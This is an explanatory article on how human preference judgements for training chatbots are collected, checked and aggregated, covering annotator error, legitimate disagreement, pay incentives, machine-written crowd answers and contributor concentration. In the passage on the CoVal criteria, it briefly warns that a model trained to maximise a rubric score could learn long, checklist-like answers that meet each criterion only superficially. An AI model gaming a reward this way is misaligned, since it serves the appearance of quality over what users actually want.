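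The gap between these figures arises because people disagree. If 65 out of 100 people prefer one response, a score that puts it first matches the group's overall preference but only 65% of individual choices, which is the most any single score could match. CoVal scores are therefore more useful for predicting what a group will like on average than what a particular person wants. Even for the group, they put about a quarter of pairs in the wrong order.

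The test may also have inflated the scores, because the researchers wrote one of the three responses with the criteria in mind. On the original responses, agreement with the crowd's ranking was only 0.61 for the full version and 0.58 for the core. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the two studies directly because they used different sets of responses.

Written criteria are useful because people can inspect and dispute them. One prompt came from a parent who wanted to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5-Thinking met all four core criteria and GPT-5-Chat met two. One criterion GPT-5-Chat missed was encouraging the parent to express unconditional love. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't push this can remove the criterion and recalculate. GPT-5-Thinking still scores higher, meeting all three remaining criteria while GPT-5-Chat meets two.

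The core version leaves out much of the disagreement that makes the full version interesting. In another prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued. The full version includes a criterion that the chatbot should state a clear moral objection, and another that it should keep a neutral, non-judgemental tone. The core version omits both. Its four criteria are that the chatbot should give a legal warning, challenge the stereotype, make the business case for women leaders and not encourage men-only advertising. It also drops the ratings, so all four criteria count equally.

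The validation could hardly detect this loss, because it compared the two versions with the crowd's order, which is itself an average that hides minority views. The two versions ordered about 90% of pairs the same way and predicted the crowd's order equally well. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants.

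This matters more if developers train models on such criteria, a practice that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes. Hitzig and colleagues recommend CoVal mainly for diagnosis and research, because a model trained to maximise the score could learn to write long, checklist-like answers that meet each criterion only superficially.

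## Telling error from real disagreement

When one contributor picks the warm response about the presentation and another picks the brisk one, somebody may have clicked carelessly, or the two may want different things from a chatbot. A single comparison doesn't show which. Four ideas help to separate the possibilities:

- Reliability is how far a recorded judgement reflects what the contributor would say with care.
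- Accuracy is how often judgements match the correct answer, so it applies only where there is one.
- Agreement is how often contributors give the same answer.
- Legitimate disagreement occurs when people judge carefully and still differ, because the question allows more than one reasonable answer. Researchers often call this human label variation, a term that Barbara Plank proposed in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022).

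Two people who believe the same medical myth agree with each other, but both are wrong. Someone who always wants brisk advice gives reliable judgements, though no fact makes this preference accurate or inaccurate.

### Two explanations for 75% agreement

Suppose two annotators check responses for factual errors. Each is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time.

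Now suppose 85% of a population prefer warm responses, 15% prefer brisk ones, and nobody makes a mistake. Two people drawn at random agree when both are in the majority or both are in the minority, which again happens 74.5% of the time. The same agreement rate now needs a different reaction, because better training would help the fact-checkers, but training everyone to prefer warmth would only hide what 15% of people want.

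Asking the same person again can separate error from real disagreement. Fact-checkers who make fresh mistakes each time would match their own earlier answers only 74.5% of the time, while people with firm preferences would always match theirs. Real contributors fall in between. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators scored some images twice. Their scores correlated at 0.788 with their own earlier scores, compared with 0.673 between different annotators. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the same pairs of responses again after a delay, in reverse order. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale, although different annotators still disagreed about meaning and overall similarity. Reversing the order helps catch people who always click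 on the left, who would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

Repeating a question doesn't reveal a misunderstanding that a person holds consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test.

Having many people judge each item shows which items they disagree on. If everyone is equally careless, the level of disagreement is about the same on every item. Real disagreement tends to be concentrated on contested items, with the same people on the same side each time. It is easy to miss when only a few people judge each item. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reused 12 items on which earlier annotators had agreed unanimously, and found that a new group's answers still varied.

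Annotators' written reasons can distinguish a mistake, such as "I thought this library existed", from a preference, such as "I prefer short answers". They also show when annotators gave the same label for different reasons, which happened on about 13% of items in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023).

But people can justify choices they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare chatbot responses and explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants detected only 9% of the swaps, and some praised the substituted text in detail. Reasons written afterwards are therefore weaker evidence of what drove a choice. The original choices were not necessarily random, since participants may have forgotten what they read or not bothered to object.

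### What errors do to the scores

Suppose contributors accidentally reverse a fifth of their choices. If the warm response is truly 1 point ahead, 73.1% of careful people would pick it. After the reversals its share is

0.8 × 73.1% + 0.2 × 26.9% = 63.9%

and the Bradley–Terry model estimates a gap of only 0.57. This is worse than having a fifth of people click at random, which left a gap of 0.77, because half of all random clicks land on the intended answer anyway.

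The same error rate shrinks a gap of 2 to 0.99 and a gap of 3 to 1.22. The gaps stay in the same order, so uniform error mainly makes differences harder to detect, and a developer can compensate by collecting more comparisons.

When error rates differ between topics, they can change which preferences appear stronger. Suppose contributors reverse 40% of their choices on difficult medical questions and none on recipes. A gap of 2 between a safe and a dangerous medical answer shrinks to 0.31, while a gap of 0.5 between two recipes stays at 0.5. A reward model trained on this data would score the recipes further apart than the medical answers. The same distortion occurs if careless contributors happen to judge most of the medical questions.

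Errors that mostly go in one direction can reverse a result. If 60 out of 100 people prefer the shorter answer, but 18 of those 60 pick the longer one because it looks more thorough at a glance, the longer answer wins 58 to 42. Recruiting more people with the same habit would only make the wrong result look more certain.

Wu tested the effect of random errors on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people compared chatbot responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which a routine check would probably miss. The average margin by which the model scored chosen responses above rejected ones was more sensitive, halving once about 16% of labels were wrong for a small model, or 33% for a larger one.

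It also mattered which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls, the smaller model's preference changed on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the clearest 30%. This is worrying because people are probably most likely to make mistakes on close calls.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Two people who answer by tossing coins agree on half of all comparisons. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that luck would produce:

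kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two answers are equally common, annotators who agree 74.5% of the time have a kappa of 0.49. The correction matters more for rare labels. Two people who each mark a random 5% of responses as toxic will agree on 90.5% of responses without reading any of them, so two annotators who each mark 5% as toxic and agree on 92% have a kappa of only 0.16. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can handle many contributors and sparse data.

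Neither measure shows who is right. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), exact agreement fell from 62% among three experienced annotators to 39% in the next round, when a new annotator joined two experienced ones. The newcomer saw stigma in 67% of the items, while the other two saw it in 30% and 25%. These figures show that the newcomer had a lower threshold for stigma, but not whether it was too low.

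### Majority votes and the Dawid–Skene method

If each annotator is right 70% of the time and they make mistakes independently, the majority of three is right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), and the majority of five 84%. But a simple vote weights careful and careless annotators equally.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the correct answers and the annotators' accuracy together. As *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) explains, their method gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each true answer. The matrix can describe someone who catches every factual error but also raises many false alarms. The example below uses a simpler version, which gives each person a single accuracy and assumes both answers are equally likely at the start.

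Ana, Ben and Carla check ten responses for factual errors. They all agree on three. Ben is outvoted on three others, Carla on another three and Ana on one.

1. Take the majority's answers as provisionally correct.
2. Score each person against them. Ana gets 90%, and Ben and Carla get 70% each.
3. Use these scores to reconsider the response on which Ana was outvoted. The evidence for Ana's answer is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the evidence for the other answer is (0.7 / 0.3)² = 5.4. Ana is now probably right, with a probability of 9 / 14.4, or 62%.
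4. Score everyone again, weighting each possible answer by its probability. Ana stays at 90%, while Ben and Carla fall to 63%. The probability that Ana was right rises to 75%.
5. Repeat until the numbers settle.

Nobody supplied the correct answers, so Ana's high score comes entirely from agreeing with other people. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the full method on simulated data with 12 annotators, two of them adversarial. With five labels per item, majority voting recovered 87.3% of the correct answers and Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4%. Without the adversarial annotators, Dawid–Skene's advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points.

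Sparse data makes agreement-based scores less dependable. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) gives the example of an excellent annotator who shares items with only five others. If three of them are careless, the excellent annotator looks careless too.

### How a minority can look like bad annotators

Dawid–Skene assumes that every item has one correct answer. Suppose a minority of contributors sincerely disagree with everyone else on 40 items out of 100. They match the consensus on only 60, so the method rates them as 60% accurate, and each of their answers multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 1.5. An answer from a majority member rated 95% accurate multiplies those odds by 19. If seven minority members and one majority member judge the same contested item, the method still picks the majority member's answer, because 1.5⁷ is about 17.

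In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated this problem with 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another, and five labels for each of 500 items. Dawid–Skene and four other standard methods recovered the majority's opinions well, but became less accurate about the minority's opinions as more items divided the groups.

NUTMEG estimates a separate answer for each group and treats annotators as careless when they disagree with their own group. In a simulation, its estimates of how careful each annotator was had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes a single answer. The simulation favoured NUTMEG by giving every member of a group the same opinions. On real data, NUTMEG helped models predict ratings of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

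It also needs many labels from small groups. Five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of annotators, but a group that made up 10% would have needed more than 15. Somebody must also choose the groups. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators by how often they agree, and *ARTICLE* (2024) judges each annotator by how consistent their own labels are, which gives some protection to people with unusual views.

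### How much of the disagreement is error?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgements behind two public preference datasets. Annotators diverged on 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

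They then read samples of the disputed comparisons to work out why annotators had disagreed. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed, played a part in 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore looks legitimate, although this classification rests on the researchers' own reading. Hiring experts wouldn't necessarily remove it, since *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among mental-health experts to their different professional frameworks.

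Ordinary reward models' scores obscure such disputes. Zhang and colleagues trained one of these models on HelpSteer2's combined ratings. The response it scored higher led by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, and still led by 1.34 when they strongly disagreed.

Audits of HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset now mainly of historical interest, show how hard it is to measure error. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to judge each comparison four times. It reversed the original label on 20,938 of 76,256 training pairs (27%). Another 5% were unusable for reasons such as identical responses or a toxic chosen response. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimated the noise at 39% in HH-RLHF but only 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset.

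Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied how much contributors had to decide for themselves. They used GPT-4o to judge pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF against 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs, so contributors had to decide which principle came first. On some other pairs, no principle favoured either response.

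When the principles reached a consensus, meaning at least one of the 21 favoured a response and none opposed it, HH-RLHF's contributors chose the other response 28.9% of the time. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which is too strong, because the contributors may have cared about something outside the principles, or GPT-4o may have applied the principles badly. GPT-4o's choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but GPT-4o had also determined what the consensus was.

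| Source | What the HH-RLHF labels were compared with | Share that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4's choices | 27% |
| Buyl and colleagues | Principles applied by GPT-4o, where none conflicted | 29% |
| The dataset's creators, cited by Wu | Researchers' choices | 37% |
| *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* | An automatic estimate of noise | 39% |
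| Wu | Choices of 50 new participants | 44% |

None of these figures is a true error rate, because each depends on the standard of comparison. If GPT-4 rates thorough answers higher and a contributor sincerely prefers short ones, Liu and colleagues' method counts that preference as an error.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that datasets should keep every annotator's label instead of a single combined one, because preserving human variation is a *Selbstzweck*, or an end in itself. The practical case is at least as strong, since researchers can average individual labels later but cannot recover them from an average. HelpSteer2's first release contained only average scores, and Zhang and colleagues could study its disagreements only because its creators supplied the individual scores. Individual labels make it possible to test for error, but keeping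 them also keeps every mistake, so researchers still have to run those tests.

Ghafouri and colleagues ran such tests on two newer datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. One PRISM contributor rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms contributor rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0. In 16.7% of cases where a PluriHarms contributor rated two prompts with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points.

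The less consistent half of PluriHarms contributors rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be arithmetical, since someone who rates everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also say it is unknown whether removing these people would produce a better reward model.

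### Why models agree with one another more than people do

In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three PhD students and six language models compare 300 pairs of Chinese responses. Any two students agreed on 77–80% of the pairs, while any two models agreed on 90–96%.

High agreement can be a sign of quality, but models also agree because their mistakes are not independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons with reference answers. The models were 91–93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two judges who are each 92% accurate would agree 85% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but about 94% of the time at that correlation, because they would more often be wrong on the same items.

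Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

By this measure, the three leading models provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten judges, made from five smaller models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges.

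Similar training data and tuning methods could explain the shared mistakes, but the experiment didn't establish the cause. Some of the apparent mistakes may instead be errors in the reference answers, since accurate models would all appear to fail wherever the reference is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the reference labels barely changed the correlation for the smaller models, but a few wrong labels would make up a much larger share of the apparent errors of a model that is 92% accurate.

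Where people legitimately disagree, adding more models helps little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared 32 models with large groups of people on questions such as whether one statement follows from another. The models' mix of answers matched the human mix only about as well as the answers of two to four randomly chosen people would.

Disagreement between models can still show where human judgement is most needed. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two people judging whether an answer was correct disagreed in 27% of the cases where two model judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate where the models agreed. A developer could send the cases where the models disagree to more people. But the two models shared about two-thirds of their errors, so cases where they agree still need checking against a small set of trusted human answers, as Hossain and colleagues recommend.

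## Low-effort and machine-written answers

A company that sends its hardest comparisons to people relies on them to read the responses. Checking two long responses properly may take ten minutes, while picking one at random takes seconds, and the database records the same click either way. At $1 per comparison, a careful contributor earns $6 an hour, while someone who skims each pair for a minute earns $60. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party chooses how hard to work and the other suffers from poor work but cannot see the effort.

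### A model of effort and pay

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe an annotator by a single quality level, η (eta), which is the share of comparisons the annotator considers carefully. On the rest, the annotator picks at random. A higher η takes the annotator more effort and benefits the company, but the company can't observe η, so it checks n judgements and bases the pay on the result. The annotator knows the pay rule in advance and chooses the η that gives the best balance of money and effort.

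The company can ask an expert to judge the same comparisons, or show the annotator some comparisons twice. In both cases the chance of a match is

P(match) = (1 + c × η) / 2

where c measures how informative the check is. Someone who always flips a coin matches half the time. For repeated items, c is 1 minus twice the rate at which careful annotators contradict themselves. For expert checks, c is small when the comparisons are close calls, because two careful people will often choose differently.

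If careful annotators and experts both split 90 to 10 on a typical comparison, c is 0.64. A fully careful annotator then matches the expert 82% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items matches 76% of the time. Telling these two annotators apart, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, takes about 440 checks. For checks that repeat an item, if careful annotators contradict themselves 5% of the time, c is 0.9, the match rates are 95% and 86%, and about 110 checks are enough. On comparisons that split 60 to 40, c for the expert check falls to 0.04, so that check is almost useless.

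Even an ideal expert check needed 100 to 500 judgements per annotator on three of the four real datasets that Liu and colleagues examined. They point out that an annotator might produce only 1,000 judgements a week, so a company that could afford this much checking could have the experts do the annotating instead.

The case for repeated items depends heavily on the assumption that low-effort contributors answer at random. Repeated items catch tired or random clicking but miss consistent habits, such as pasting every question into a chatbot that gives stable answers.

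The model can also be used to compare paying a bonus for reaching a threshold with paying for each match. Suppose the company repeats 100 comparisons, with c at 0.9, and pays a $100 bonus for at least 90 matches. A fully careful annotator gets the bonus 99% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items gets it 16% of the time. But an annotator who is careful on 95% of items, which most companies would be happy with, loses the bonus about one time in nine. If the company paid $1 per match instead, this annotator would earn about $93 on average, and usually within two or three dollars of that.

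Most people dislike this kind of risk, so a company has to pay them extra to accept it. Liu and colleagues prove that with n checks, the company's loss from not observing quality perfectly shrinks in proportion to 1/n when pay is proportional to matches, but only to 1/√(n log n) with a bonus. Four times as many checks would cut the first loss to a quarter and the second to a little under half. No other pay rule makes the loss shrink faster than 1/n. These results come from proofs and simulations, and nobody was paid under either contract, but they are a reasonable argument for making frequent, cheap checks and avoiding all-or-nothing bonuses.

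### The market in 2026

AI developers buy much of this work through intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, and pay varies widely. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that Mercor has more than 100,000 experts in its network and puts their average pay at $111 an hour. The average for all AI trainers is $31, simple tasks pay $12 to $25, and some workers report earning as little as €3. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys.

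Similar work can also pay very differently. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares advertised rates on public job boards. On 4 December 2026, the advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance that was open to US residents was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows Katya, a former content marketer. Mercor interviewed her using an AI named Melvin. She then had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software. For her first project, she wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers. The project stopped after two days, and Mercor later cancelled it. She received another offer on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after signing. She accepted and worked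 until she had to sleep.

Hourly pay removes the reason to rush but gives people a reason to work slowly. Time limits can then bring back the pressure to rush. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes companies that cut the time allowed for a task and withheld pay from people who overran. A person who might lose the job tomorrow also has less to gain from a reputation for careful work, and someone working late into the night will make more mistakes. High pay could help by giving people more to lose if a company catches them cutting corners, but it also makes faking qualifications more tempting. These effects are plausible, but none of these reports measured judgement quality.

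Monitoring can also hurt honest workers. Dagens PS reports that one worker lost their account and $3,000 in unpaid earnings because of a cheating accusation that they deny. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider found Scale AI spreadsheets that labelled some contractors as cheats and listed others as mistakenly banned.

### Scale AI's work for Google

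The best-documented failure of quality control is "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme meant to supply Google with specialists' judgements. According to internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024, the programme received a large amount of spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by GPT models. The magazine Inc. obtained the documents, and Landymore summarises its report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

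Former contractors told Inc. many spammers still got paid, and that some whom Scale AI had removed came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. A former manager said nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees the work required, and that Scale AI once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. In its guidelines, Scale AI told staff to refuse or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. It also advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect machine-written text.

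A Scale AI spokesperson said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The claim about safeguards could be true even if everything the contractors said is accurate, because they described spam entering the system, and Scale AI could have removed it before delivery. How much spam reached Google is unknown, but the former manager said there were too few people to track the spammers down, so it is hard to believe that Scale AI removed all of it. Excluding whole countries was a poor substitute for checking individuals, since it shut out honest contributors and did little to stop anyone with a VPN.

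### How many contributors use language models?

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a classifier on older human summaries and ChatGPT summaries, then applied it to 46 new ones. It labelled 21 of them (46%) as machine-written, or 15 (33%) at a much stricter threshold.

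The following month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about a third of 168 workers on Prolific, another platform, had used a language model for the same task. They then tested countermeasures on 720 more workers. They estimated that 27.6% used a language model when there were no countermeasures, and 15.9% when workers were told directly not to use AI and saw the abstract as an image, so that they couldn't copy its text. Chatbots can now read images, so showing the abstract as an image would probably be less effective today.

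Later evidence suggests the problem has persisted. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to look for machine-written answers in seven surveys. It flagged 6% of answers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and 31% of answers from 2023 and 2024. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen machine-written ones, and the others may have missed some. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using language models for open-ended questions. Nine of the paper's own 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

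About a third is therefore a reasonable guess for chatbot use on open-ended writing tasks, but these studies did not measure how often people use a chatbot to choose between two responses. A chatbot saves little time on short comparisons, which are quick to do anyway, but on long ones it saves people all the reading, which is most of the work.

A machine-made choice may be more accurate than a hurried human one. In the Prolific experiments, summaries that the classifier labelled as machine-written kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for human ones. But they were much more alike. A developer who wants a model's opinion can also query a model directly for far less money.

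### Checks and what defeats them

Known-answer questions, or golden questions, are items with a settled answer that a company mixes in with the rest. An annotator who answers half of all items carefully and guesses between two answers on the others has a 75% chance of passing one clear known-answer question, but only a 6% chance of passing ten in a row. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) acknowledges that annotators can defeat these questions by working together to identify them. It proposes choosing preference questions whose answers are highly certain. These questions are fair to people with unusual tastes, but they are easy enough that a language model will probably get them right too.

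Completion time is the simplest check. Of the 44 researchers who had seen machine-written answers, 28 treated unusually fast completion as a sign of machine use. The check catches people who click through everything in seconds, but a cheat can get past it by leaving the page open for a few minutes before submitting. It can also wrongly flag experts who work fast.

Records of copying and pasting have similar problems. In 41 of the 46 Mechanical Turk summaries, workers pasted something, often phrases from the original abstract. Blocking paste makes cheating harder but also removes a useful clue for detecting it.

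Text detectors make too many mistakes to establish whether a particular answer was machine-written. In the Mechanical Turk study, Veselovsky and colleagues found that GPTZero, a popular detector, recognised only six of ten summaries written by ChatGPT. Their own classifier was at least 97% accurate in tests, but they built it only for that task and the 2023 version of ChatGPT. More capable models aren't necessarily better detectors. When Zhang, Katoh and Pei used GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 42% of the answers written before ChatGPT was released.

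Another method generates likely answers in advance and looks for close matches. In a test at a strict setting, it wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the older answers, but it flagged just 2% of the newer ones, so it probably missed many that were machine-written. Most detectors also fail when machine-written answers are paraphrased.

When most workers are honest, even a fairly low false-alarm rate can mean that many of the people flagged did nothing wrong. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 workers use a chatbot, and a detector catches 60% of them while wrongly flagging 6% of everyone else. It would flag 60 chatbot users and 54 honest workers. The detector is no help when contributors only click on the better response, because they write no text for it to test.

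### Scoring workers by what they share

Peer prediction scores workers by how much information their answers share with other workers' answers, so it needs neither text nor known correct answers. Like kappa, it can't rely on raw agreement, which is misleading when one label is rare. Suppose 5% of comments are toxic and careful workers label 90% of comments correctly. Two careful workers agree on 82% of comments, but someone who labels everything "not toxic" without reading agrees with a careful worker on 86%.

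A method called correlated agreement solves this by subtracting the rate at which two workers' labels match on different comments. Two careful workers' labels match 82% of the time on the same comment and 76% of the time on different comments, so each scores 0.82 − 0.76 = 0.06. The lazy worker's label matches a careful worker's 86% of the time in both cases, so the lazy worker scores zero.

Workers who copy from the same chatbot can defeat this method, because their answers depend on the item and match closely. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) presented a remedy at NeurIPS in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The company asks a language model to answer the same questions, then makes the subtraction only between questions on which the model gave the same answer. The result measures the information that workers share beyond what they could have got from the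 model.

Suppose workers compare 200 pairs of responses, and the company's model picks the longer response in 100 pairs and the shorter one in the other 100. In each group of 100, two careful workers both agree with the model on 60 pairs, both disagree with it on 20, and disagree with each other on 20. Workers who copy from a chatbot give the model's answer 95% of the time, because chatbots vary a little from run to run, and the pairs on which these workers differ from the model are random.

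| Workers | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement on different pairs | Ordinary score | Agreement on different pairs with the same model answer | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful workers | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 58% | 0.22 |
| One careful, one copier | 68% | 50% | 0.18 | 68% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 90.5% | 50% | 0.41 | 90.5% | 0 |

The ordinary method scores two workers who copy the model's answers higher than two careful workers. The conditioned method gives no credit for copying, but still credits careful workers for shared preferences that the model's answers don't reflect.

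Copiers score exactly zero only if their departures from the company's model are random. In tests with five real models, Zhang and colleagues found that copies from one model still had something in common after this correction. They found that a weaker assumption generally held, that careful people had more in common with one another, beyond the model's answers, than copiers did with careful people or with other copiers. The company also needs to use the same model as the copiers. If it doesn't know which one they use, Zhang and colleagues suggest trying several and taking each worker's lowest score.

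The weaker assumption guarantees only that careful work scores better than random answers, copying or a mixture of careful answers with either. It doesn't cover someone who forms a careful opinion and then combines it with the chatbot's answer to raise their score. Someone trying to save effort is unlikely to do this, but a hostile contributor might.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot responses, replacing some of the annotators with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common answer. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen real annotator scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat (50% is no better than chance). The conditioned method averaged 85%, against 70% for ordinary correlated agreement, 68% for Dawid–Skene and 65% for counting agreements. In the worst tenth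 of trials, the three older methods scored 45% or lower, so they tended to rank cheats above real annotators. The conditioned method scored 77% or lower in the same tenth.

The advantage over the best alternative was much smaller, at one or two percentage points, on three sets of labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments. Dawid–Skene often did better when no cheats were copying a model. The simulated copiers used models that are now old, and real cheats may be less predictable. Some of the "real" annotators may also have been cheating, which would make every method look worse than it is.

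An average of 85% is useful for deciding whose work to examine but too low to justify withholding pay. The method also assumes that workers are broadly interchangeable, so, like Dawid–Skene, it may give low scores to careful people with unusual tastes.

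## Contributor imbalance

A database can misrepresent people's preferences even if every contributor is careful and honest. A few people may supply most of the judgements, some groups may hardly take part, and some views may be missing from the responses contributors can choose from. Limiting the most active contributors doesn't add the preferences of people who never joined, and recruiting those people helps little if no response expresses what they think.

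### When a few people do most of the work

Unequal effort is normal among volunteers. *Investigating Ortega Hypothesis in Q&A portals* (2019) examined Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. About 48% of users had posted exactly one answer, while one user had posted 33,135.

Suppose one person makes 500 comparisons between warm and brisk chatbot responses, and 99 other people make five each. The first person supplies just over half of the 995 comparisons. If that person picks the warm response 30% of the time and everyone else picks it 60% of the time, brisk responses win 55% of the comparisons, even though 99 of the 100 people pick warm ones more often.

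The effective number of contributors measures this concentration:

effective number = 1 / (sum of squared shares)

A share is the fraction of all comparisons that one person made, and the effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. A hundred equally active people have an effective number of 100. In the example, the busy person's squared share is 0.2525 and the other 99 people's squared shares add up to 0.0025, so the effective number is 1 / 0.255, or about 3.9. Two comparisons drawn at random have a 25.5% chance of coming from the same person, the same as if about 3.9 people had split the work equally.

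The effective number of contributors doesn't show whether a very active contributor has unusual tastes. When calculated for the whole database, it can also hide items that only a few people have compared. If one enthusiast made every comparison involving an obscure video, the effective number for that video is 1, however many people use the site.

Paid datasets can be concentrated too. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) notes that 115 people produced Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and that 28 of them made most of the comparisons. If those 28 had made half the comparisons and the other 87 had made the rest, with the work split equally within each group, the effective number of contributors would have been about 85. The 28 made more than half, so the true figure was lower.

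### What the remedies cost

A developer can give each contributor equal weight or cap the number of comparisons counted from each. Both remedies reduce the influence of some good data, and whether this matters depends on how much contributors' judgements differ.

Suppose people pick the warm response 60% of the time on average, but individuals vary around this with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the estimated average, follows from

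error² = sum over people of weight² × (0.04 + 0.20 / number of comparisons)

The weights add up to 1. The 0.04 is the variance between people, and the 0.20 is the variance in one person's choices from one comparison to the next. Extra comparisons from the same person reduce only the second term. The last column of the table instead gives the values for the case where everyone has the same 60% chance of picking the warm response.

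| Rule | Busy person's weight | Effective number | Error if tastes differ | Error if tastes are identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every comparison counts equally | 50% | 3.9 | 10.2 points | 1.6 points |
| At most 20 comparisons per person | 4% | 92 | 2.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Every person counts equally | 1% | 100 | 2.8 points | 2.2 points |

If people's tastes differ, a cap that ignores 480 of the busy person's comparisons cuts the error from 10.2 points to 2.9. If their tastes are identical, the same cap increases the error because it discards almost half the data. Caps therefore suit questions of taste better than fact-checking, where the busiest contributor may also be the most expert.

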